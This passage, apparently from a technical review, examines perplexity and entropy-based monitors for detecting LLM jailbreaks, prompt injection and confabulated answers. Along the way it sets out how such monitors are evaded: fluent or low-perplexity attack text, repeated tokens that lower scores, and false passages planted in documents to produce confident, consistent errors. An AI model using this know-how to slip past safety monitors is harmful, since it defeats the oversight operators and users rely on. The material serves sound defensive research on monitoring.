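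Alon and Kamfonas saw the same pattern in their harmless prompts. The high scores came from single words and short phrases in conversations, particularly when they contained non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some one-word messages, such as "Yes" and "Continue", had no score, presumably because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. Short messages like these make sense as replies, so a filter that scored them together with the preceding conversation might avoid some false alarms.

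Shi and colleagues likewise warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, and that one threshold or window size may not suit every topic. Their 1% false alarm rate came from a set of emails. A programmer who receives error logs by email could see a much higher rate.

Rare languages are harder to predict than this list suggests, because a scoring model that has seen little of a language will usually predict its words badly. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, performed worse on multilingual text when it used GPT-2 instead of GPT-Neo, a model with more varied training data. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's heavily English training, which makes its probabilities for other languages weaker and less stable. Alon and Kamfonas also used GPT-2 to produce their figures.

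But perplexity is an average per token, and tokens are much shorter in some languages than in others. *zip2zip* (2025) reports perplexity per byte for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model, which was 1.59 on Wikipedia articles and 1.88 on multilingual web pages. Perplexity per token is this figure raised to the power of the average number of bytes per token. At four bytes per token, the Wikipedia text would have a perplexity of 6.4 and the multilingual text 12.5. At two bytes per token, the multilingual text would have a perplexity of only 3.5. So a language that the model predicts badly can still have a lower perplexity than English if its tokens are short enough.

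*Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) found this effect in practice. It compared models trained on one southern Indian language each with a model trained on four. The multilingual model seemed to predict Tamil better, with a perplexity of 44.0 against 50.8 for the Tamil-only model. Measured per byte, however, the single-language models did better in all four languages, including Tamil. The multilingual model's tokenizer had made its perplexity misleadingly low. All the perplexities were between 30 and 54, which also shows that text in these languages need not have a high perplexity under a model trained on them.

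Scoring per byte would not make one threshold fair to every language either. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a character in Khmer script typically takes three bytes while a Latin letter takes one. If a Khmer sentence and its English translation have the same total surprisal, the Khmer sentence gets a lower score because that total is divided by more bytes.

These results make it risky to copy a threshold from one model to another, or from English to another language. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) criticizes language-model perplexity partly for this reason, and proposes a score based on short word sequences that does not depend on the model under attack. This would give all models a common scale, but unusual word sequences would still score high whatever their purpose. None of these studies measured perplexity on dialects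 or on news from after the scoring model's training. Both should raise perplexity where they contain unfamiliar words, but by an unknown amount.

### Fluent attacks

A fluent attack consists of ordinary sentences, so its perplexity is unlikely to be high. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 had about the same perplexity as harmless prompts. Their classifier missed all 23 of the jailbreaks in the test set.

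Shi and colleagues found the same for instructions planted in emails. They used three automated methods to write the instructions. One added random-looking tokens, and the other two wrote natural language. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the filter caught 75% of the random-looking attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the natural-language attacks on either model. Of the window sizes tested, 20 tokens worked best and raised detection of random-looking attacks to about 90%.

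In a later test on Gemini 2.0, the filter gave little protection even against random-looking attacks. With the threshold again set to a false alarm rate of 1%, the best attack of this kind succeeded in 97.8% of cases, compared with 98.6% without a defence. The detection rate covers all the strings that a method generates, while the success rate describes only the most successful one, so a filter that catches three strings out of four still fails if the attacker can keep using the fourth. The best fluent attack succeeded in 99.8% of cases. Attackers can also aim for low perplexity, which *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes as a de facto requirement for attacks since filters became established.

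Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report the largest recent test of fluent attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of six defences that inspect or alter a model's input. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-play scenarios and hypothetical questions, and tried each on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, among them Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Phi-4. They tested the perplexity filter with windows of ten tokens and five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records, and the filter flagged none of them.

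The attack succeeded in 346 of the 3,000 records. These records cover five thresholds, so the count corresponds to about 69 successes in 600 conversations, or 11.5%. The rate was 13.3% without any defence. Four of the six models refused every prompt with no filter in place, and nearly all the successes came from the other two, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. Most of the safety in this test therefore came from the models' own training.

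In the audit, a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records, or 27%, although no perplexity score had crossed a threshold. It removed only attacks, because all the prompts were jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues do not define the rule or describe which prompts it removed. Judging by its name, it may compare the number of tokens with the number of words or characters, which would pick up odd spellings and symbols. The rule must have depended on something besides the prompt and threshold. Otherwise, each decision would have been repeated for all six models, and the total would have been a multiple of six, which 803 is not.

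The audit ran no harmless prompts through the filter, so it's unclear whether the token-ratio rule singled out attacks or would have removed 27% of any text. The result of no detections is also hard to interpret without harmless prompts, and because the test contained no optimised strings, it doesn't show that this version of the filter would have flagged anything. Pratap and colleagues also define the attacks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, which makes a low detection rate almost certain. They further claim that fluent attacks score lower than harmless text, not just in the same range, but testing this would require harmless prompts. The main finding is still believable, because two earlier studies with different attacks and scoring models also detected no fluent attacks.

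### Repeated text

Alon and Kamfonas confirmed that repeated text can score even lower than ordinary writing. The search program they used starts with 20 exclamation marks separated by spaces and replaces them step by step. Some of the prompts it produced still had the original exclamation marks, and all of these had a perplexity below 18. The predictable marks lowered the average for the whole prompt, including the harmful request at the start.

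Alon and Kamfonas did not count these prompts as attacks because they had not got past any model's safeguards. The prompts do show that nonsense can either raise or lower perplexity. Twenty random tokens raise the score into the tens of thousands, while twenty exclamation marks can bring it below that of a normal question.

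## Entropy of the answer

A filter that scores the prompt can't catch an ordinary question that leads to an invented answer. To find confabulations, a monitor has to measure the answer, and a common measure is entropy. The idea is that a model without the relevant knowledge will spread its probability over several answers.

### From tokens to meanings

The cheapest version needs only one answer. The model has an entropy $H_t$ over the possible next tokens at each position, and the monitor averages it over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

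$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

This average mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". If these openings are equally likely, the first token has an entropy of 1.10, even though all three answers name Paris.

Semantic entropy is meant to ignore the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in a conference paper in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* a year later. It has four steps:

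1. Put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning.
3. Give each group a probability.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A general-purpose language model can check this, and so can a smaller model trained to recognise entailment.

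Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, and the simplest rule sets each group's probability to its share of the answers:

| Meaning (invented figures) | Answers | Probability $p$ | $-p \log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over wordings would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If those ten answers all named Canberra, the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be zero. The semantic entropy would also be zero if all ten named Sydney.

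A second version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, averaged per token so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. The counting version also works when a model's probabilities aren't available, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers formed two groups and the model looked uncertain. The system can also mistakenly group different answers together. In an example from OATML, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

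OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once, because of the extra answers and the comparisons between them. Using fewer samples reduces the computation but makes the estimate worse, and with only one sample the counting version always gives zero.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, instead calculate what the entropy is likely to be, given the samples so far. Suppose that three meanings are possible and every division of probability among them is equally plausible beforehand. Their basic formula then gives 0.83 after one sample, 0.47 after ten identical samples and 0.91 for the Canberra example. The estimate stays above zero after ten identical samples because the model might still give a different answer next time.

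The full method also uses the probability of each sampled sentence. If the model gives one sentence a probability of 0.9, all other meanings together can have at most 0.1. The method samples until the estimate is precise enough, so clear cases need fewer answers. Ciosek and colleagues reached the same AUROC as the original method with 59% of the samples.

### How well it finds wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. The averages for the three model families were all between 0.78 and 0.81.

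Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A claim looked doubtful if the new answers disagreed with it or with one another. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

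Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for unstable errors, but their test counted every wrong answer as a target, including errors the models had learned from their training data. They therefore regard the 0.79 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects unstable errors. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic".

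### Variety without error

A request with many right answers can have higher semantic entropy than a question the model is unsure about. If ten answers to the request for a desert animal name five species twice each, the entropy is 1.61, compared with 0.90 in the Canberra example. An ambiguous question can also raise entropy. A model asked when "the war" ended might answer 1918 half the time and 1945 the other half, giving an entropy of 0.69 even if it knows both dates.

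Ciosek and colleagues say that they do not separate this kind of uncertainty from ignorance. A better estimate of the entropy can't separate them either, because the true entropy is high in both cases. Telling them apart requires other measurements, such as how the answers change when the user clarifies the question.

Attacks and nonsense can affect semantic entropy only through the answers they produce. When Cherepanova and Zou gave Llama and Vicuna models a string of random tokens, the models typically replied that it made no sense. Ten such replies would form one group with an entropy of zero, and so would ten refusals to help with an attack. If a jailbreak gets a model to tell a forbidden recipe as a bedtime story, ten of those stories may all differ, but so would ten harmless bedtime stories. A low score can therefore come from a correct answer, a refusal, a complaint about garbled input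 or an error the model makes consistently.

### Errors that stay the same

Repeatable errors can lower the overall AUROC considerably. For Llama 3.1 8B, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.88 on unstable errors and 0.46 on repeatable ones. A test set with equal numbers of both would give 0.67, and one where three quarters of the errors were repeatable would give 0.57.

A false source can lead a model to make the same error repeatedly. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question fifteen times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. With the false passage, the share of correct answers per question clustered near zero.

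Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that the models mostly answered correctly on their own but incorrectly with the false passage. They measured uncertainty from the raw scores $z_v$ the model computes before softmax, not from the variety of the answers. In the most certain parts of the wrong answers, this uncertainty was as low as in the right ones. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B gave a higher score to the first piece of a false president's name from the passage than it had given to "Joe" without a passage.

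An attacker who can edit a document the model reads could exploit this. The resulting answers would be wrong and probably consistent, and a monitor based on uncertainty might trust them as much as correct ones. Zhou and colleagues call these errors confabulations, although the model had support for them in a false passage.

### Errors against a given text

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, distinguish factual errors from contradictions of a text the user supplied. If the text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but contradicts the text. That counts as a mistake when the task is to summarize the text or answer a question about a contract.

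Hajji and colleagues tested six open models, most with 7 to 10 billion parameters. They measured errors about the world using questions based on Wikipedia and questions about things that don't exist. They measured errors about a given text using passages that lacked the answer, contradicted known facts or contradicted themselves. They sampled ten answers per question to compute semantic entropy.

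Semantic entropy was the best method for finding errors about the world, but it generally failed to find errors about the given text. For Qwen 2.5 7B on self-contradictory passages, its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Perplexity and average token entropy did little better, at 0.50 and 0.51. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 for the same model when all the datasets were pooled, so anyone who looked only at the pooled figure would miss this failure.

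Hajji and colleagues infer that contradictory passages lead to uniform answers instead of varied ones. For example, a model given a passage with two founding dates might choose the first date every time. The researchers had more success with an attention-based score, which combines the probability of each token with how strongly the model draws on the user's text while writing it. This score reached 0.72 on the self-contradictory passages and required only one answer. The researchers had tuned one of its settings on the same benchmarks, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

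The two studies of misleading passages also define errors differently. When a model repeats a false statement from the passage, Zhou and colleagues count the answer as wrong, while Hajji and colleagues count it as right in one of the tests they use, because the task is to follow the passage. Which standard applies depends on the user's request and can't be determined from the entropy of the answers.

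### Agreement and token confidence

If semantic entropy misses repeatable errors, another signal might catch some of them. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by which signals should be able to reveal them. One axis is whether repeated answers agree. The other is token confidence, which is high when the model gave high probability to the tokens it wrote. Together they define four cells, whose initials spell the name:

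| | Answers differ | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift: agreement scores and judges should work | Entrenched: only an independent judge should work |
| Low token confidence | Confabulation: all three should work | Knotted: token scores and judges should work |

A judge here is a language model that rates whether an answer is correct. Chauhan uses "Confabulation" only for unstable errors with low token confidence. Drift errors are unstable too, while Entrenched and Knotted errors are repeatable.

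Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia, HaluEval contains questions chosen to provoke false answers, and PopQA asks about people and things that range from famous to obscure. The questions from SelfAware have no known answer, so the right response is to admit this. Chauhan compared fifteen scores, computed from five sampled answers where a score needed several. Six measured agreement, including semantic entropy, five used token probabilities, and four came from judges. The AUROCs were:

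| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Best agreement score | Best token score | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| HaluEval | Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
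| PopQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| SelfAware | Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

On trivia, the best scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama but only from 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o. Chauhan attributes the drop to a shift towards Entrenched errors in stronger models. If that were the cause, an outside judge should have kept its advantage, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best judge of GPT-4o's answers, did no better than the other methods.

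The grading may also have contributed. An answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer, so a correct answer that used a different name counted as an error. GPT-4o answered 80% of the trivia questions correctly and Llama 59%, so these grading mistakes could make up a larger share of GPT-4o's apparent errors.

Grouping answers by meaning did not always help either. On Llama's trivia answers, semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a score based on average token entropy. On GPT-4o's answers to PopQA, the score based on token entropy was better, at 0.80 compared with 0.59.

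Chauhan also gives enough counts to calculate how a monitor would perform if it combined two signals. Llama got 205 trivia questions wrong and 295 right. The best agreement score flagged 142 of the wrong answers and 58 of the right ones. The best token score flagged 147 wrong answers and 64 right ones. A monitor that flagged an answer when either score did would catch 170 of the 205 errors (83%) but also flag 93 of the 295 right answers (32%).

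Neither score flagged the other 35 errors, which fall in the Entrenched cell. That cell also contains 202 of the right answers, because a model that knows the answer repeats it with high confidence too. About 85% of the answers in the cell are right, but the two thresholds can't separate them from the 35 errors.

### Unanswerable questions and unfamiliar names

On SelfAware, every method performed near or below chance. For GPT-4o, thirteen of the fifteen scores had an AUROC under 0.5. Chauhan's explanation is that the models fabricated answers confidently and repeatably, so agreement and token scores could not detect the fabrications, and that the judges, lacking the same knowledge, did not recognise them.

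The evidence for repeatability is good for Llama but weak for GPT-4o and Gemini. About 62% of Llama's answers fell in the Entrenched cell, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 71% for Gemini. But for those two models, Chauhan measured agreement by checking for identical wording, and this score was zero for every question. The threshold then put every answer on the "agree" side, so the 72% and 71% reflect only token confidence.

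The grading of answers to these questions was also crude. A program counted an answer as a fabrication unless it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no clear answer", which gave fabrication rates of 88% to 93%. An answer that set out several opposing views without such a phrase would have counted as a fabrication, so the true rates may be lower. The near-chance results are still a reason not to rely on these scores for such questions.

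Chauhan then tested whether Llama's activations contained information that the output scores lacked. A probe trained on the last layer's activations to recognise correct trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on other trivia questions but 0.44 on SelfAware. Chauhan had compressed the model to save memory, but the uncompressed model gave nearly the same result, 0.43. Probes on layers 8, 16 and 24 of 32 scored 0.63, 0.47 and 0.61, respectively.

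After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.73. Only 36 SelfAware answers counted as correct, so even this result is uncertain. It suggests that an earlier layer may hold some information that the last layer lacks. The same possibility motivates attempts to measure entropy at intermediate layers.

In PopQA, by contrast, between 38% and 50% of answers about the least-read Wikipedia subjects fell in the Confabulation cell, the largest share for each model. This fits the finding by Hajji and colleagues that semantic entropy works well for questions about the world, including those about things that don't exist. When a model has to invent a birthplace, many towns are possible answers, and it may name a different one each time.

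But some questions have an obvious default answer. Chauhan notes that when asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model sometimes confidently repeats a common answer such as "politician". About 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers about obscure subjects were in the Entrenched cell, though that count includes any correct ones. So whether a model's answers vary when it lacks knowledge may depend on the question as much as on what the model doesn't know.

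### Consistency and truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the whole approach rests on a category error, because most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are a form of clustering, or sorting items into groups without knowing the correct labels. A clustering algorithm can measure how tight its groups are but not whether they correspond to anything real. Semantic entropy likewise measures how much the answers agree, so ten answers with the same meaning get the same low score whether they are true or false.

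Chen and colleagues extend the argument to methods that compare answers in a network of similarities and to methods that ask a model how likely its own answer is to be true. They exclude average token entropy, comparisons between separately trained models, and detectors trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

They also find that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. They had Qwen 2.5 32B answer questions from one dataset and listed the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and from the model's rating of its own answers shared about 15% of their entries, against 10% expected by chance. For the most uncertain 30%, the overlap was about 37%, against 30% by chance. These figures are calculated from the similarity scores they report. At most one of the two methods can therefore be a good guide to what the model doesn't know on this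 dataset.

Chen and colleagues consider the reply that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, whether or not the belief is true. A measure that assigns high confidence to a false belief would then be working correctly. They accept that such a measure is useful for research but not for safety, where users need to know which answers are wrong. They add that researchers themselves evaluate these methods by whether they predict wrong answers.

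A more practical reply is that agreement can be useful without being the same as truth, as long as it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. This holds when the errors are unstable. If agreement had no connection with correctness, the AUROC would be about 0.5, but it averaged 0.79 in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues found 0.88 for unstable errors.

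Chen and colleagues answer that such averages come mostly from easy cases and hide the confident errors that do the most harm. They propose allowing false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers and measuring how many errors a method still catches. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible score, so any threshold that flags that answer also flags every other one. Their criticism is correct for these errors, but calling the methods "fundamentally blind to factual reality" goes too far, because the methods catch many wrong answers that change from sample to sample.

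How useful these measures are in practice depends on the mix of errors. Tan and colleagues found that a larger share of errors were repeatable in larger models. Chen and colleagues point out that as the randomness in choosing tokens approaches zero, all the samples become identical and detection falls to chance. The same error can therefore be repeatable at one randomness setting and unstable at another, so a threshold chosen at one setting may not work at the other.

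### How often current models guess

A model can also avoid confabulation by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that compares AI models, measures how often models fail to do this. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

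The rate thus covers only questions the model did not answer correctly. It doesn't separate unstable errors from repeatable ones, so we can't use it to predict how many of the wrong answers semantic entropy would flag.

In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked two other models highest for correct answers on this test, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

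The test's net score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that rate was 11% and the net score was 54, which implies about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones. Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable but less than a quarter as many wrong ones, because it usually declined when it didn't have a correct answer.

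## Entropy inside the network as a sign of attack

The entropy of an answer is measured after the model's last layer. A monitor with access to the activations can also compute an entropy at every earlier layer, even while the model is still processing the prompt. Researchers have tried this to detect both attacks and confabulations.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens* takes the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. It dates from a 2020 blog post by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to compute its raw scores, then

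$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Each of these distributions has an entropy, so a single pass over a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model gives a grid of 1,600 entropies. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) counted how many tokens it took to cover 60% of the probability at each layer, to check what changes in entropy mean. When the entropy rose from one layer to the next, this number usually rose too, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.88 in four models.

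The probabilities are only a rough guide to what a middle layer contributes, because training fits the conversion to the last layer's activations. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer. Implementations can differ in whether they rescale the activations before converting them, as the model does after its last layer. Without this step, doubling the length of an activation vector doubles all the raw scores, which lowers the entropy, so the entropy partly measures the vector's length.

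### Trends along the prompt

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to look for attacks in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three collections for testing whether models refuse. The harmless prompts came from UltraChat (ordinary requests to an assistant), the harmless part of WildJailbreak, and JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in style. The main results leave out JailbreakBench and pair each of the three harmful sets with each of the other two harmless sets, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each of the six pairings.

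At each of eight layers per model, the researchers summarised the entropies along the prompt in two ways. Static measures, such as the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation, ignore the order of the values. Trend measures depend on it. Kendall's tau, for example, compares every pair of positions and subtracts the share of pairs in which entropy falls from the share in which it rises:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

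The sequence 5, 3, 4, 1 has one rising pair and five falling ones, so $\tau = -0.67$. The reversed sequence has the same mean, maximum and standard deviation, but $\tau = 0.67$. Another trend measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

That direction depends on the model. Harmful prompts had a stronger downward trend than harmless ones in Llama and Qwen, and a stronger upward trend in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated the direction for each model on separate data and kept it fixed. With the wrong direction, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.20. So although the method trains no classifier, it still requires examples of harmful and harmless prompts for every new model. The researchers add that further training may change a model's direction.

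They report their main results at about 69% of each model's depth, the position that worked best on average. The table gives AUROCs there and at the last layer, averaged over the six pairings:

| Measure | Llama, 69% | Llama, last | Qwen, 69% | Qwen, last | Gemma, 69% | Gemma, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity (trend) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Kendall's tau (trend) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
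| Mean (static) | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation (static) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Maximum (static) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

These figures, which come from the supplementary tables of Nikolenko and colleagues, don't really support their conclusion that static measures carry little signal. The mean at the last layer does nearly as well as monotonicity on Llama and Qwen, and the maximum beats both trend measures on Gemma. The advantage of Kendall's tau is that it works about equally well on all three models at a similar depth, while the best static measure changes from model to model.

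The supplementary tables probably overstate how well the weaker measures work. None of their AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that each was computed in whichever direction works better for that pairing. Kendall's tau at Gemma's last layer has an AUROC of 0.55 there but 0.46 in the main results, where the direction is fixed.

The best depth also varies by model. Kendall's tau peaked at 81% of the depth in Llama, 56% in Qwen and 54% in Gemma. The researchers describe the signal as concentrated in the middle layers, which fits Gemma best. In Llama, monotonicity stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 at every tested layer from 12% to 81% of the depth.

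### Attack, topic or phrasing?

Most of the prompts that Nikolenko and colleagues call jailbreaks are plain harmful requests, with no trick to get past a refusal. The researchers did not check whether any prompt produced a forbidden answer. Judging by the versions they list, the Llama and Gemma models were base models, which are not trained to refuse. The experiment therefore mostly compares harmful requests with harmless ones, and the two groups may also differ in topic, length and phrasing.

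Phrasing may account for some of the signal. In the supplementary tables, the mean entropy of the first three tokens alone had an average AUROC of 0.92 on Qwen, 0.82 on Gemma and 0.77 on Llama, at the same 69% depth. Activations at a position in these models depend only on the tokens up to that point, and three tokens can show that a prompt opens with a command such as "Write a" but are rarely enough to state a harmful request.

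Prompt length could also affect the trend. If entropy changes mostly over the first few words, as context builds up, that change dominates the trend in a short prompt but barely affects it in a long one. Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with perplexity, length and topic as future work.

The result depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used for comparison. Those from JailbreakBench include "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste" and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. Against these prompts, the average AUROC of monotonicity fell from 0.94 to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen, and from 0.76 to 0.44 on Gemma. The paper attributes the fall to how closely the wording of these prompts resembles that of harmful ones.

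But overlap alone would give an AUROC of about 0.5. For Llama, with StrongREJECT as the harmful set, the AUROC was 0.09, so the signal separated the two sets very well but in the wrong direction, rating the harmless prompt as more harmful in 91% of pairs. This is easier to explain if the signal measures something about how people write such prompts than if it measures harmful intent. Nikolenko and colleagues themselves say that it reflects a prompt's structure instead of its harmfulness, and that it works only relative to a chosen set of harmless prompts.

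Ali and colleagues found that internal entropy varies strongly with ordinary features of a task. They recorded entropies at every layer while models wrote, then classified each recording by comparing it with labelled ones. This identified whether the task was to continue a story, count its words or extract its main idea, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98 in six models. Poems, scientific texts and chat logs were about as easy to tell apart. These findings make it more likely that topic and style drive the results on prompts, but don't prove it, because the entropies come from generated text.

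### Where an optimised attack begins

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) used the entropy of the model's final predictions, without a lens, but their test shows more clearly what triggers the signal. Each of their 1,012 attacks was a harmful request followed by machine-optimised text, often in readable language. They deliberately compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts that had a similar range of perplexities, so perplexity could not separate the two sets (AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models).

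Their detector takes its idea of normal entropy from the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model. It expresses each later entropy as a distance $z_t$ above or below the system prompt's median, in units of its typical spread, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t)$$

If the distances are 1, −2, 1, 1, 1, the total goes 1, 0, 1, 2, 3. The total falls back after a brief spike but keeps growing during a lasting rise until it crosses the alarm threshold.

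This gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91. On Llama 2 7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and it flagged all of these only after the optimised text had begun, never during the harmful request before it. So this detector responded to the attack text rather than the topic. At the same threshold, the published scores imply that it caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts.

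The running total contributed more to detection than entropy did. On the same model, the procedure reached an AUROC of 0.92 with surprisal and 0.88 with entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that harmless prompts unlike those used to set the threshold could trigger false alarms, and recommend checking the false-alarm rate across languages and subjects.

They also observe that ordinary and malicious requests have similar output entropy, but the last-layer mean separated the two groups well in the experiments on Llama and Qwen. The studies used different models and different harmless prompts, so the comparison set may again explain the disagreement.

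### Attention entropy

Entropy can also describe where a model takes its information from. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer's attention part, assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, and the weights add up to one. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measure how widely a head spreads its weights $p_i$ over $K$ tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

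Equal weights on four tokens give a normalized entropy of 1, all the weight on one token gives 0, and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68. These values are averaged over the heads in one layer and over several recent positions.

They consider the absolute value of attention entropy an unreliable sign of risk. A harmless prompt can spread attention widely, and a malicious one can concentrate it, for example by using a short template or encoded instructions. In their own measurements, attention entropy at many layers separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems almost perfectly. But when they replaced the mathematics problems with general harmless instructions, the AUROC at many layers fell close to 0.5 or below it.

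Dang and colleagues therefore compare each prompt with itself. They compute a baseline $H_{\text{base}}$ from the end of the prompt, then track the entropy $H_t$ of the most recent tokens as the model writes:

$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$$

The margin $\delta$ discounts small increases. If a language or writing style raises attention entropy by the same amount throughout, the subtraction removes that increase. The method then divides the difference by its typical recent size, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and takes a running average, $C_t$.

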